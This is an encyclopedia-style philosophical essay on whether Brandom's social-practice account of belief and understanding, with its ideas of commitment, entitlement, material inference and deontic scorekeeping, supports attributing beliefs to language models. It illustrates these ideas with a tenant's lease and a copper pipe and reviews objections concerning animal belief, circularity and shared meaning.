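# Whether social-practice accounts of mind support attributing beliefs and understanding to language models

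## What is being asked when someone asks whether a language model believes or understands?

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then train further to converse, reason or act. People who use these models say things like "it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" or "it didn't understand the question", much as they would about a person. Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are ever literally true. Much of the disagreement is about what believing and understanding are, in people as well as in machines. Some philosophers, following Hegel, Wittgenstein, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, hold that to believe something is to have a certain standing in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. On this social-practice account, whether a model believes something depends on whether it has that standing.

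Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chat window and asks whether she will get her deposit back if she moves out in March. The model answers that she will, because the deposit is refundable. She points to a clause on page nine under which the landlord keeps the deposit of anyone who leaves before June. The model replies that the clause does apply to her and that she should not count on the money. It is natural to say that the model believed she would get her deposit back and then changed its mind, but what would make that true?

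### Intentional states

Belief is an intentional state, meaning a mental state that is about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the definition "intentionality is aboutness". The tenant's belief that the deposit is refundable is about the deposit, and so is her hope that the landlord will relent. Intending to do something is only one intentional state among many, and the technical term has no special connection with it.

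According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), belief in this sense is roughly the attitude of anyone who takes something to be the case, and it requires no reflection, as when people believe that they have heads without thinking about it. Nothing in the model was pondering the deposit when it answered, but that does not count against its having a belief about the deposit.

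The fact that a model's sentences are about something does little to show that the model has beliefs, though. The printed lease is about the deposit too, because people wrote and read its sentences, and nobody thinks the lease believes anything. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys several philosophers who think a model's sentences get their meaning in a similar second-hand way, from the human writing in the training data. If these philosophers are right, a model's sentence can be meaningful, and even true, without expressing anyone's belief.

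### Useful attributions and true ones

People attribute beliefs to many things because it helps them predict what those things will do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of a chess computer that will not take a knight because it "knows" that doing so would lose it a rook. An electrician explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. It means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act accordingly.

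The alternatives are to predict from physics or from knowledge of what the designers built a system to do, and neither helps much with a language model. Nobody could have worked out the model's answer to the tenant from the voltages in a data centre. But anyone who supposes that the model takes the deposit to be refundable can predict that, if she asks about her moving budget, it will tell her to include the money.

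So attributing beliefs to a language model is useful. Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour over a large enough range, the system is a believer in the fullest sense and there is nothing further to find out. Some of the instrumentalists described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accept that belief attributions are useful but deny that they are ever strictly true, even of people. On the common-sense view, which falls between these two, people literally have beliefs, but lightning has wants only figuratively. The puzzle is whether a language model has beliefs literally or only figuratively.

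The stock examples of thermostats and chess computers are less helpful here than they used to be. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) observe in *Belief* that much of the classic literature counted them as believers only on quite permissive theories. Language models might qualify on a wider range of theories if their representations of the world turn out to be rich enough.

### Two families of answer

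On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, to borrow another of Dennett's comparisons. It is an internal matter of fact about which outsiders make educated guesses. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept something close to this. They take a belief to be an inner state that represents the world and helps to cause behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, gives it no thought for several days, then recalls it while watching a video about molluscs and says it aloud. Kai's belief is the stored representation, or the state of having it stored. On this view, to find out whether the model believed what it told the tenant, researchers would look inside the network for a pattern of activity that carries the information that the deposit is refundable and that steers what the model goes on to write.

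The woman is a tenant because she signed a lease, because her landlord and the courts hold her to it, and because she can hold the landlord to it in turn. A brain scan would not reveal this. On the social-practice account, believing is much more like being a tenant than like having a virus. Someone who tells a friend that the deposit is refundable has vouched for it. The friend may rely on it, ask how she knows, and complain if it turns out to be wrong. Whether the model believed its answer then depends on whether it was bound in this way by what it said, or only produced the words that a speaker who was bound would produce.

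This changes why it matters that the model withdrew its claim when the tenant objected. If belief is an inner state, the withdrawal is rather weak evidence about that state. On the social-practice account, giving up a claim when faced with a conflicting clause is part of what it is to hold the claim.

Representational and social-practice accounts can also differ on what has beliefs. On many representational theories, a jay that remembers where it buried an acorn has a belief about the acorn. Brandom (2014), in *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism—and Back*, would credit the jay only with practical intentionality, the skill with which intelligent animals that lack language treat things as food, predators or rivals. Believing that something is the case requires concepts and judgments, and Brandom calls this discursive intentionality. A machine might be the opposite case if it could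 argue competently but researchers found nothing inside it that looked like a stored belief.

Brandom accepts that the inner representations described by cognitive science help to explain causally how creatures do what they do. But he resists calling those representations beliefs, because he thinks belief belongs to the whole person who speaks and acts.

Many theories fit neither family. Dennett, for example, thought a suitable pattern of behaviour was enough for belief, even without an inner sentence or a community.

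### From Kant to Brandom

This history of the social-practice account largely follows Brandom's own reading of earlier philosophers, starting with Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century. As Brandom reads Kant, judging differs from what merely natural creatures do because whoever judges is responsible for the judgment. Someone who judges that a deposit is refundable has to fit that judgment together with the rest of what she judges, by drawing out its consequences, finding reasons for it and rejecting whatever conflicts with it. If she then reads a contract clause that conflicts with her judgment, she has to give something up. Kant also replaced the single concept with the whole judgment as the smallest unit of awareness, because nobody can be responsible for the concept "deposit" on its own.

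A Kantian judge could apparently do all this alone, but Hegel made it depend on other people. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), he wrote that self-consciousness exists "only by being acknowledged" by another, and he argued that the acknowledgment must be mutual. In his famous example, a master extracts recognition from a bondsman, but it doesn't satisfy him because it comes from someone he has made dependent on him. Brandom takes from Hegel the idea that norms, the standards by which people count as responsible or mistaken, come from public practices in which people recognize one another.

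In his work of the 1930s and 1940s, Ludwig Wittgenstein told philosophers to look at how people use words instead of searching for meanings behind that use. He also supplied what Brandom regards as the master argument for starting from practice. People can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a tenant and her landlord disagree about how to apply a clause in their lease, so they draw up a second document on how to read the first. They can disagree about that document too, and a third would have the same problem. If every rule needed another rule to settle its application, nobody could ever apply one. So people must treat some ways of acting as correct in practice before anyone has written them down.

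In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that knowledge requires more than reliable reporting. Suppose that Jones says "This is green" when, and only when, he is looking at something green in good light. A thermometer is reliable about temperature in much the same way, but it knows nothing. To have knowledge, Jones must also recognize the authority of his own report. He has to know that his saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of something green, so he cannot know even this simple fact without knowing many others. Calling his state knowledge therefore places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as a doctor might describe his pulse.

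Sellars made this claim about knowing. Someone could accept it and still hold that believing is different, since people believe things for bad reasons and sometimes for none. Extending the claim to belief is a further step, and the whole account depends on it.

Brandom took that step, most fully in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A shorter version appears in his lectures, *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018). On his account, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others can always ask what entitles her to it. The beliefs that people express in sincere assertions are commitments of this kind. Understanding a claim means knowing what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it. Somebody who understands "the deposit is refundable" knows that the tenant may expect her money back and that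 a forfeiture clause would rule this out. Brandom calls his theory of meaning inferentialism because he explains what a claim means by its role in reasoning and introduces the idea of representing the world only later.

### Sapience and sentience

Brandom calls conceptual understanding "sapience" and contrasts it with "sentience", the kind of awareness that people share with many animals that have no language. A dog in pain is sentient but, in this usage, not sapient.

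Public argument about whether language models "understand" often fails to distinguish sentience, which concerns whether a model feels anything, from sapience, which concerns whether it grasps, for example, what "refundable" implies and excludes. An answer to one question does not obviously settle the other. Brandom mentions "artificial sapience in non-sentient (because nonliving) computers" as a subject his approach might clarify. He assumes here that computers do not feel and leaves open whether they could understand. Some philosophers doubt that anything could understand without feeling, but that conclusion needs an argument because it does not follow from the meanings of the words.

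### How a language model is made and used

Engineers make a language model in stages, as Millière and Buckner explain. In pretraining, the network processes a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words, divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, written P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should get the highest probability. Prediction depends on context, and a mechanism called attention lets the network connect related words, such as "it" and "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

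Post-training turns a base model into one that can hold a conversation with a tenant. Developers train the base model on examples of prompts with good responses. People then rank alternative responses, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Where a program can check the result, for instance by running code against its tests, developers also use automatic feedback. The most advanced models also learn to write out reasoning before they answer. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this teaches a model norms or only regularities.

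Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a language model cannot believe anything because it just predicts the next word. People who commit this fallacy overlook the model's later training and mistake the objective that shaped the model for a complete description of what it does. Inferring real understanding from fluent answers is no safer, since a model can reach a right answer through a superficial pattern.

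The software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model extends that text token by token. When the tenant objects, the text includes both her objection and the model's earlier answer. The conversation ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights, so once it ends, nothing in the network records that the model withdrew the claim. A developer can keep such a record by adding a memory, a store of notes that the software feeds into later conversations. Developers also build agents by connecting models to tools such as search engines and email and letting them carry out tasks over many steps. An agent could write to the landlord as well as advise the tenant about her deposit.

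By late 2026 the strongest models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Older examples of failure should therefore be used carefully. Millière and Buckner cite a 2023 finding that models made mistakes on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. That finding describes the models of 2023, so an argument that language models cannot understand anything should not rely on it.

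## What do believing and understanding consist in, on the social-practice account?

Brandom explains belief by starting with what people do when they make claims. The more usual approach starts with beliefs, which people then put into words for others. In *Articulating Reasons*, a shorter introduction to the ideas of *Making It Explicit*, he calls claiming and believing two sides of one coin. He means that nobody can explain either one without mentioning the other, and that a person could assert anything she can believe. His view allows that people leave some beliefs unsaid and say some things they don't believe.

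### Commitment and entitlement

Suppose Nadia and Tom are clearing out an old house and want to sell the scrap metal. Nadia points at a pipe and says that it is copper. According to Brandom, in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, a claim like this has two effects. Nadia lends Tom her authority, so he may tell a dealer that they have copper to sell and, if the dealer doubts it, send him to Nadia. She also becomes responsible for justifying the claim or taking it back if Tom has good grounds to challenge it.

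Nadia has undertaken a commitment to stand by her claim that the pipe is copper and to accept what follows from it, for instance that the pipe is metal and conducts electricity, even if neither thought has crossed her mind. If she then carelessly lets a live wire touch the pipe, she has failed to take account of something she is still committed to.

In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom argues that claims must generally have consequences. He imagines someone who says that he just believes cows look goofy, and that nothing follows from it. One belief like that is conceivable. But if all of a person's supposed beliefs were like that, we could learn nothing else about him from what he was disposed to say, and there would be no point in calling them beliefs.

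Entitlement is the right to a commitment, and Nadia can have the commitment without it. If she only guessed that the pipe was copper, she is just as bound by her claim, and Tom has just as much right to complain when the dealer turns them away. Asking someone for reasons makes sense only because people can be committed to things they aren't entitled to. Nadia might show her entitlement by pointing to the colour of the pipe or by saying that a plumber told her. If a plumber told her, she inherits his entitlement, and Tom can inherit it from her.

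Brandom thinks the ordinary word "believe" can mean either being committed to a claim or acknowledging it. Suppose someone believes that Kant revered Hamann, and also that Hamann was the man people called the Magus of the North. She is committed to Kant's having revered the Magus of the North, even if she has never put the two beliefs together. She therefore believes it in the first sense, but in the second sense only if she acknowledges it. Because people switch between these senses, Brandom prefers to speak of commitments, and he remarks, "I don't officially believe in beliefs."

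A person can acknowledge a commitment without saying anything, by using it as a premise in her reasoning, including reasoning about what to do. If Nadia silently puts the pipe in the box for copper, she has acknowledged the commitment about as clearly as if she had spoken. The account therefore allows for unspoken beliefs, but only in someone who can take part in the practice of making claims.

### The parrot and the child

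Wanderer observes in *Parrots* that Brandom has several times introduced his view by asking what distinguishes a parrot that reliably squawks "That's red" when it sees something red from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances.

Reliability doesn't distinguish the person from the parrot, because a trainer could in principle make the parrot just as reliable. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, adds that a thermostat responds reliably to cold, and that even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. He agrees that the person understands the word, but he thinks that saying so, or saying that she is aware of the colour, only names the difference without explaining what understanding is.

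A child who says "That's red" about a ball knows that the ball is coloured and that it is not green. If someone tells her that another ball is scarlet, she is ready to call it red too. If her brother insists that the first ball is green, she will argue with him. Brandom's parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet" or as ruling out "That's green". Its squawk therefore commits it to nothing, and since a report is a kind of commitment, the parrot reports nothing. Its owner could still use the squawks to find out which things are red, as she might use a thermometer to find out the temperature.

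The child sees that the ball is red and says so, without inferring it from anything else she knows. Brandom accepts that such reports are not inferred, but he requires that they can serve as premises. A standard of correctness would not be enough to make the parrot's noise a report either. Brandom imagines a community whose members treat a particular noise as the right response to red things and correct anyone who makes it at the wrong time. They have a norm but not the concept of red, because they draw no conclusions from the noise and never give reasons for it.

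So nobody can have just one concept. Someone who grasps "red" must also grasp some of the words connected with it, such as "coloured" and "green".

For Brandom, understanding a word means knowing both when to apply it and what follows from applying it. He imagines someone with an infallible detector that lights up in front of "gleeb" things. That person could sort gleeb things from the rest without a mistake and still have no idea what calling something gleeb says about it. Conversely, a civilian might know that a soldier who is AWOL can be arrested, but if she has no idea what a soldier has to do to be AWOL, she doesn't properly understand the term. Brandom takes this view from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that learning to use a statement means learning both what justifies it and what accepting it involves.

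Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. In Brandom's example, a metallurgist understands "tellurium" better than he does because she has mastered far more of the inferences that involve it. He has only a crude version of what she knows, but he can still use the word and be wrong about tellurium.

### Material inference

The inferences that matter here are mostly what Sellars called material inferences, which are good or bad because of their subject matter rather than their logical form. "The pipe is copper, so it conducts electricity" is a good inference because of what copper is, and the same inference about a rubber pipe would be bad. In Brandom's examples, someone who knows that Pittsburgh lies west of Princeton concludes that Princeton lies east of Pittsburgh, and someone who sees lightning expects thunder. Accepting inferences like these is part of having the concepts of east and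 west, or of lightning and thunder.

A logician might object that the argument about the pipe has a hidden premise, "If it is copper, it conducts electricity", which makes the argument valid whatever "copper" means. Sellars dismissed this view as a dogma, using the example "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet". For Brandom, the only evidence that people grasp such a premise is their ability to tell good inferences about copper or rain from bad ones, so he sees nothing to gain by also crediting them with an unspoken mastery of logic.

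He also argues that material inference comes before formal validity in the order of explanation, because we can define formal validity in terms of material inference but not the reverse. An inference is formally valid if it is good and stays good however we replace its non-logical words. "The pipe is old and it is copper, so it is copper" survives any such replacement, but the inference about electricity fails if we replace "copper" with "rubber".

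### Incompatibility

Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. Under this definition, people can be committed to two incompatible claims, and often are, but they cannot be entitled to both.

Brandom uses incompatibility to define a strict kind of entailment. One claim, p, entails another, q, when everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. If I(p) stands for the set of claims incompatible with p, then:

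p entails q exactly when I(q) ⊆ I(p)

Every claim incompatible with "this is metal" is also incompatible with "this is copper". For example, "this is wholly wood" and "this is wholly glass" are each incompatible with both. So "this is copper" entails "this is metal".

The entailment does not run the other way. "This is wholly aluminium" is incompatible with "this is copper" but compatible with "this is metal", and one such claim is enough to show that "this is metal" does not entail "this is copper". In Brandom's own example, which has the same structure, "vermilion" entails "red" because whatever is incompatible with a swatch's being red is also incompatible with its being vermilion.

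Brandom defines entailment here using only what people can be committed and entitled to, without the notion of truth. He needs such a definition to explain the meaning of claims by their use and introduce truth afterwards.

Many everyday inferences are weaker than strict entailments. "This is metal" is a good reason to expect that a thing is solid at room temperature, but mercury is a metal and is liquid. The claim "this is liquid at room temperature" is therefore incompatible with the conclusion but compatible with the premise, so the inference fails the test for strict entailment. Brandom describes such inferences as preserving entitlement, meaning that someone entitled to the premise has some entitlement to the conclusion but isn't obliged to accept it. Other inferences preserve commitment, meaning that anyone committed to the premise is thereby committed to the conclusion. He holds that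 every strict entailment preserves commitment and that every inference that preserves commitment also preserves entitlement, but that neither holds in reverse.

### Keeping score

In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom describes conversation as "deontic scorekeeping", where "deontic" means having to do with obligation and permission. Like players keeping score in a game, each person keeps track of what everyone, herself included, is committed and entitled to. A remark's significance is how it changes this score, and understanding the remark is knowing what changes to make.

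Nadia and Tom's conversation about the pipe might go as follows. Tom found the day before that a magnet stuck to the pipe, but he hasn't yet mentioned this. The scores below concern only Nadia's claim that the pipe is copper.

| What happens | Nadia's score for herself | Tom's score for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nadia claims that the pipe is copper. | Committed and entitled | Committed and entitled |
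| 2. Tom objects that a magnet sticks to it. | Committed, and owes Tom an answer | Committed, and owes him an answer |
| 3. Nadia accepts this but stands by her claim, because she thinks magnets stick to any metal. | Committed and entitled | Committed but not entitled |
| 4. Tom tells her that if a magnet sticks to a pipe, the pipe isn't copper. | Committed, and owes Tom an answer | Committed but not entitled |
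| 5. Nadia takes back her claim and says that the pipe must be steel with a copper coating. | No longer committed | No longer committed |

At the start Tom thinks Nadia is wrong, but he doesn't blame her, because the pipe's colour is decent evidence and she knows nothing about the magnet. Their scores diverge at the third move, which leaves Nadia committed to saying both that the pipe is copper and that a magnet sticks to it. Tom treats these claims as incompatible, so on his score she has lost her entitlement to call the pipe copper. Nadia sees no conflict, so on her own score she has met the challenge.

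Finally, she replaces "copper" with a claim that fits both the colour and the magnet. She can keep some of what followed from her original claim. She is still committed to the pipe being metal, but her reason is now that it is steel.

This game has no official scorer. Brandom distinguishes a normative status, such as being committed or entitled, from a normative attitude, which is taking someone to have such a status. He holds that the statuses are social and that people's attitudes towards one another create them. When Tom challenges Nadia, he treats her as someone who can bind herself by what she says, and when she answers, she treats him as someone with the standing to ask. Following Hegel, Brandom thinks this recognition has to be mutual.

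### "She believes that" and "it is true that"

After her third move, Nadia takes herself to be committed to the pipe's being copper, so she is also prepared to say that this is true. Tom attributes the commitment to Nadia but will not undertake it himself, so he can say "she believes that it is copper" but not "it is true that it is copper". On Brandom's account, a speaker uses "she believes that" to attribute a commitment to someone else and "it is true that" to undertake one.

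Brandom explains knowledge in the same way. Philosophers have traditionally defined it as justified true belief. To treat Nadia as knowing that the pipe is copper, Tom would have to attribute the commitment to her, attribute entitlement to it, and endorse the claim himself. These correspond to belief, justification, and truth. At the first move he does the first two but doesn't endorse the claim, so he takes her to have a justified belief that is false.

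Brandom argues that this does not make truth a matter of opinion, even though Tom decides what is true by consulting his own commitments. His argument again uses incompatibility. Compare "there is copper underground" with "I am committed to the claim that there is copper underground". A speaker who is committed to the first is also committed to the second, so a theory based only on when people may assert things would have trouble telling them apart. But "rational beings never evolved" is incompatible only with the second, because if it were true the speaker could not be committed to anything, while there could still be copper underground. So the claim about copper is not about anybody's attitudes, even though people's attitudes make it possible to claim anything. Critics dispute whether this gives Brandom all the objectivity he needs.

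The two perspectives also help Brandom explain how thoughts can be about things. In his example, a prosecutor says that the defence attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The attorney protests that what he believes is that the man who just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor replies that he has shown this very man to be a pathological liar. They agree about what the attorney said, and neither thinks that liars make good witnesses. The prosecutor could more fairly say that the attorney believes *of* a pathological liar *that* he is a trustworthy witness. The part after "that" gives the commitment the prosecutor attributes to the attorney, while the description after "of" is one the prosecutor takes responsibility for himself. According to Brandom, talk of what a belief is about lets people with different beliefs identify a common subject, so that one person can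 use what another says as a reason.

To do this, Tom has to be able to draw conclusions from Nadia's claim using the premises she accepts and, separately, using his own, which is more demanding than keeping a list of who said what.

### What logic is for

At the second move in the cellar, Tom was already treating the magnet as a reason against calling the pipe copper. At the fourth, he said so, using "if" and "not". Once he had said it, Nadia could ask whether it was true, and he could support it, perhaps by trying the magnet on a copper pan.

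Brandom thinks the purpose of logical words is to make commitments like these explicit, a view known as logical expressivism. Anyone who calls Leo a lion is already committed to Leo's being a mammal. The word "if" lets them state that connection as a claim, "If Leo is a lion, then Leo is a mammal." "Not" does the same for incompatibilities, and "believes that" makes explicit the scores people keep for one another. Brandom finds the idea in the early work of Gottlob Frege, who designed a logical notation in 1879 to spell out the contents of concepts that scientists were using without quite knowing what they meant.

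Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) state that, on this view, a set of premises implies "if A, then B" exactly when those premises, together with A, imply B. This version of the rule leaves out a refinement for arguments with several possible conclusions. Someone who says "if a magnet sticks to it, it isn't copper" is therefore saying that, in the present circumstances, one may infer "it isn't copper" from "a magnet sticks to it."

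Whether this inference is good depends on the circumstances. Suppose Tom looks into the pipe and finds a steel drain rod jammed inside. The magnet may have been sticking to the rod, so the test no longer shows that the pipe isn't copper. The extra premise spoils the inference without making any of the original premises false. This never happens in standard deductive logic, which is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more.

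Hlobil and Brandom (2025), in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, develop a logic for nonmonotonic reasoning, in which adding a premise can undo a good inference. They hold that the relations between reasons and conclusions are often nonmonotonic, and that logic should make these relations explicit as they are. The rule for the conditional still works in this logic. "If a magnet sticks to the pipe, it isn't copper" is acceptable when nothing is known about the inside of the pipe, but not when the premises include the drain rod inside it.

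Hlobil and Brandom also allow that good inferences sometimes can't be chained together. "This is mercury" implies "this is metal", and "this is metal" is a good reason for "this is solid at room temperature", but nobody should infer from "this is mercury" that it is solid at room temperature. Strict entailments, as defined above, can always be chained, because if I(r) is contained in I(q), and I(q) is contained in I(p), then I(r) is contained in I(p). Strict entailment is therefore only a small part of what someone has to master to understand a word. She also needs a sense of which further facts would undermine an inference (a rod inside the pipe) and which make no difference (the age of the house), and nobody could give her a complete list in advance.

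Logic also leaves a good deal for people to decide. In his 2025 lecture handout, *Reasoning and Representing*, Brandom quotes Gilbert Harman's remark that "There is no such thing as deductive inference." Harman meant that what follows from a set of claims does not settle what a person should conclude. When Nadia saw that her two commitments were incompatible, she knew she could not be entitled to both. She still had to choose between giving up her claim about copper and doubting Tom's magnet, and a sensible choice depended on how good her evidence was for each.

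### Six criteria

Brandom's work provides a basis for six criteria for being a full participant in the practice, and so for believing and understanding things in his sense. The arrangement of the criteria is this reference's own.

1. Inference. A participant can tell, over a wide range of claims, what follows from a claim and what would be a reason for it, including when a further fact would spoil the inference.
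2. Repair of incompatibilities. When its commitments turn out to conflict, a participant gives up or revises some of them, and does so with regard to the reasons for each.
3. Scorekeeping for self and others. A participant keeps track of what it and other speakers are committed and entitled to as the conversation goes on, and doesn't confuse what it attributes to them with what it accepts itself.
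4. Entries and exits. A participant can move into language from perception, as the child does when she sees a ball and calls it red, and out of language into action, as Nadia does when she sorts the scrap.
5. Answerability. A participant is itself bound by its claims, so that others can properly demand reasons from it and hold it responsible if it has none.
6. Recognition. Others treat a participant as one who can bind itself and hold them to account, and it treats them in the same way.

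## Is the social-practice account of belief right?

The six criteria are a good test for language models only if Brandom is roughly right about what belief is, and many philosophers think he isn't. The most familiar objection is that his account leaves out animals and babies.

### Believers that cannot talk

Norman Malcolm described a case in 1972 that is awkward for the social-practice account. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog doesn't notice and stands barking up into the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, even though the dog can neither give a reason nor ask for one.

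Donald Davidson, who also held that only creatures with language have beliefs, asked exactly which belief the dog was supposed to have. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, nothing the dog does seems to settle whether it thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson also doubted that a dog could have any belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. His more ambitious argument was that to believe something, one must understand that beliefs can be false, and that creatures get this understanding only by talking with others about a world they share.

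Neither argument is very convincing. As Griffin (2018) points out in *Brandom and the brutes*, a belief can be specific without being precise. Someone can believe that many people attended a meeting without having any view about how many. The dog might likewise classify the oak in some rough way that no English word matches. As for the second argument, a person who wants to examine her own beliefs does need the idea that they may be false. But if the dog spots the cat in the maple, it will run to the maple, and it isn't clear why it would need the thought that it had made a mistake in order to correct it.

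Brandom excludes the dog for a different reason. He thinks a belief has content only where there are standards for what counts as a reason for what, and he finds those standards in the practice of making and challenging claims. On his view, the dog, like the jay with its acorn, has only practical skill.

Griffin accepts that a belief must be able to serve as a premise or a conclusion, but denies that the believer must be able to state it. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom writes that linguistic practices "suffice" to give states their content. Griffin agrees, but finds no argument in the book that they are required. Griffin also suspects Brandom of inferring what is needed to have a belief from what is needed to ascribe one. A zoologist needs language to report that a chimpanzee expects food, but it doesn't follow that the chimpanzee needs language to expect it.

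There is some evidence that animals draw inferences. In one study Griffin cites, Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and shook the empty one. Some of the apes, hearing no rattle, chose the other cup, as if they had worked out that the food must be there. Griffin also cites a 2016 study by Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey, in which 23-month-old toddlers passed a similar two-cup test. Mody and Carey then hid one prize in each of two pairs of cups and showed the child that one cup was empty. Only the other cup in that pair was certain to hold a prize. Children aged three and over tended to choose it, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not, so the toddlers may have passed the easier test just by avoiding an empty cup.

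Griffin even considers the idea that bees keep score. Researchers trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When these bees danced in the hive to advertise the spot, no other bees followed them, but many did once the researchers had towed the platform to the far shore. Wray and colleagues reported in 2008 that honeybees do not reject dances for implausible places, which counts against the interpretation that the other bees had understood the first message and disbelieved it. Griffin's argument does not depend on that interpretation.

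Whether any particular species has beliefs it can't state is debatable, but Brandom has done little to rule out that some creature does. He can fairly point out that an ape that picks the wrong cup goes hungry without letting anyone down, whereas Nadia, who vouched for the pipe, has let Tom down if it isn't copper. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the ape has no beliefs. Griffin calls the phrase "discursive intentionality" a Trojan horse because it sounds like a name for the intentionality of creatures that can talk about their beliefs, but Brandom uses it for the intentionality of creatures that have beliefs. He still needs to show that these are the same creatures. His account looks much safer as a theory of the beliefs that people can state and defend than as a theory of all beliefs.

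### Does the account go in a circle?

Brandom explains belief in terms of commitments, and commitments in terms of people taking one another to have them. But when Tom takes Nadia to be committed to the claim that the pipe is copper, he seems to believe something about her. If taking someone to be committed is itself a belief, Brandom's explanation of belief is circular.

To avoid this, Brandom begins with creatures that cannot yet think. He imagines early hominids who beat one another with sticks for some kinds of behaviour but not others. At this stage, treating an act as wrong can just be a disposition to punish it, which requires no concepts. The hominids have concepts only once their practice has the right structure.

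Hattiangadi (2003) argues in *Making it Implicit* that these hominids cannot do what Brandom needs them to do. Suppose one of them, John, points at something and makes the sounds "That's red", and later another, Emma, hits him. She may have been holding him to "That's not blue", or to "That's not grue", where "grue" is a word Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Emma's behaviour so far fits both rules and endlessly many others. Brandom himself uses this point, which he calls the gerrymandering objection, against philosophers who identify norms with regularities in behaviour.

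If we choose between the rules by saying that Emma has one of them in mind, we assume that she can already think. Something must also make it true that she understands that rule in one way and not another. If that something is a further rule, the same problem arises for how she understands the further rule, and so on, which is Wittgenstein's regress.

Brandom has always said that he isn't trying to reduce norms to anything else. On his view, norms can be explained only in terms of other norms, so a description of Emma's dispositions was bound to leave something out. Hattiangadi finds this hard to reconcile with the passages where Brandom explains statuses by attitudes and attitudes by dispositions to punish. Brandom also suggests that an interpreter attributes norms to a community when she describes it as having them. That might suit an anthropologist visiting a distant people, but the hominids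 were meant to show how a practice could contain norms before anyone could put norms into words. They can't show this if they need a modern philosopher to describe their norms for them.

Gideon Rosen raised a related objection in 1997. According to Hattiangadi, Rosen saw no sensible way in which taking something to be correct could come first and make it correct. Money seems to work like that, since a banknote is worth ten pounds because people take it to be. But to explain how people do this, we cite their beliefs about banknotes and about each other, and Brandom cannot appeal to beliefs because belief is what he is trying to explain.

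Kiesselbach, in *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, defends Brandom by analogy with paper money. Practical attitudes can validate one another, as they do when everyone accepts banknotes, and a theorist who calls some of those attitudes appropriate is expressing a practical attitude too. The explanation is still circular, but Kiesselbach thinks this is harmless because the theorist was already taking part in the practice being explained. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, finds a reading of Brandom that avoids both reduction and circularity, but only by correcting Brandom's own description of his project.

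These defences are reasonable, but they narrow what the account explains. Mutually supporting attitudes can keep an existing practice going. They don't explain how it began, or how a commitment differs from a habit in terms that don't already mention norms. The account then explains only how belief, assertion and responsibility fit together for people who already have all three. This is a serious limitation for anyone asking whether a new kind of thing has joined the practice, because no record of its behaviour will settle the question until somebody is prepared to describe that behaviour as right or wrong.

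### If meaning is inferential role, can two people mean the same thing?

Suppose Nadia thinks that magnets stick to any metal and Tom doesn't, so they draw different conclusions from "the pipe is copper". If the meaning of a sentence is its whole role in inference, they seem to mean different things by it and so aren't really disagreeing. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this kind of objection, complaining that Brandom "needs, but doesn't have" an account of which inferences give a sentence its content.

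According to Brandom (2007) in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Sellars thought that the inferences that help fix a concept are the ones that would still hold in situations that haven't arisen. If the coin in someone's pocket were copper, it would melt at 1083.4°C, so the inference from "it is copper" to "it melts at 1083.4°C" helps fix the concept of copper. But even if every coin in her pocket happens to be copper, a nickel would not become copper if she put it there, so the inference from "it is in her pocket" to "it is copper" contributes nothing to the concept. On this view, scientists who discover a new law about copper change the concept of copper. Many people find this odd, but Brandom doesn't think it counts for much against the theory.

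He instead counts all the inferences. He must therefore explain how people with different beliefs can communicate, and his main answer is that they don't need to have the same content in their heads. Suppose a hunter says "That's a deer" about an animal that Tom knows to be a horse. To predict what the hunter will try to do, Tom reasons from the hunter's premises. The hunter wants to shoot a deer, so he will aim at that animal. To predict what will actually happen, Tom reasons from his own premises and concludes that the hunter may well shoot a horse. Tom has understood the remark if he can move between these two sets of premises without mixing them up.

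Brandom compares this to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers dancing. He goes forward while she goes backward, yet they are doing one dance. Brandom thinks his critics assume that understanding has to be like soldiers marching in step, all making the same movements.

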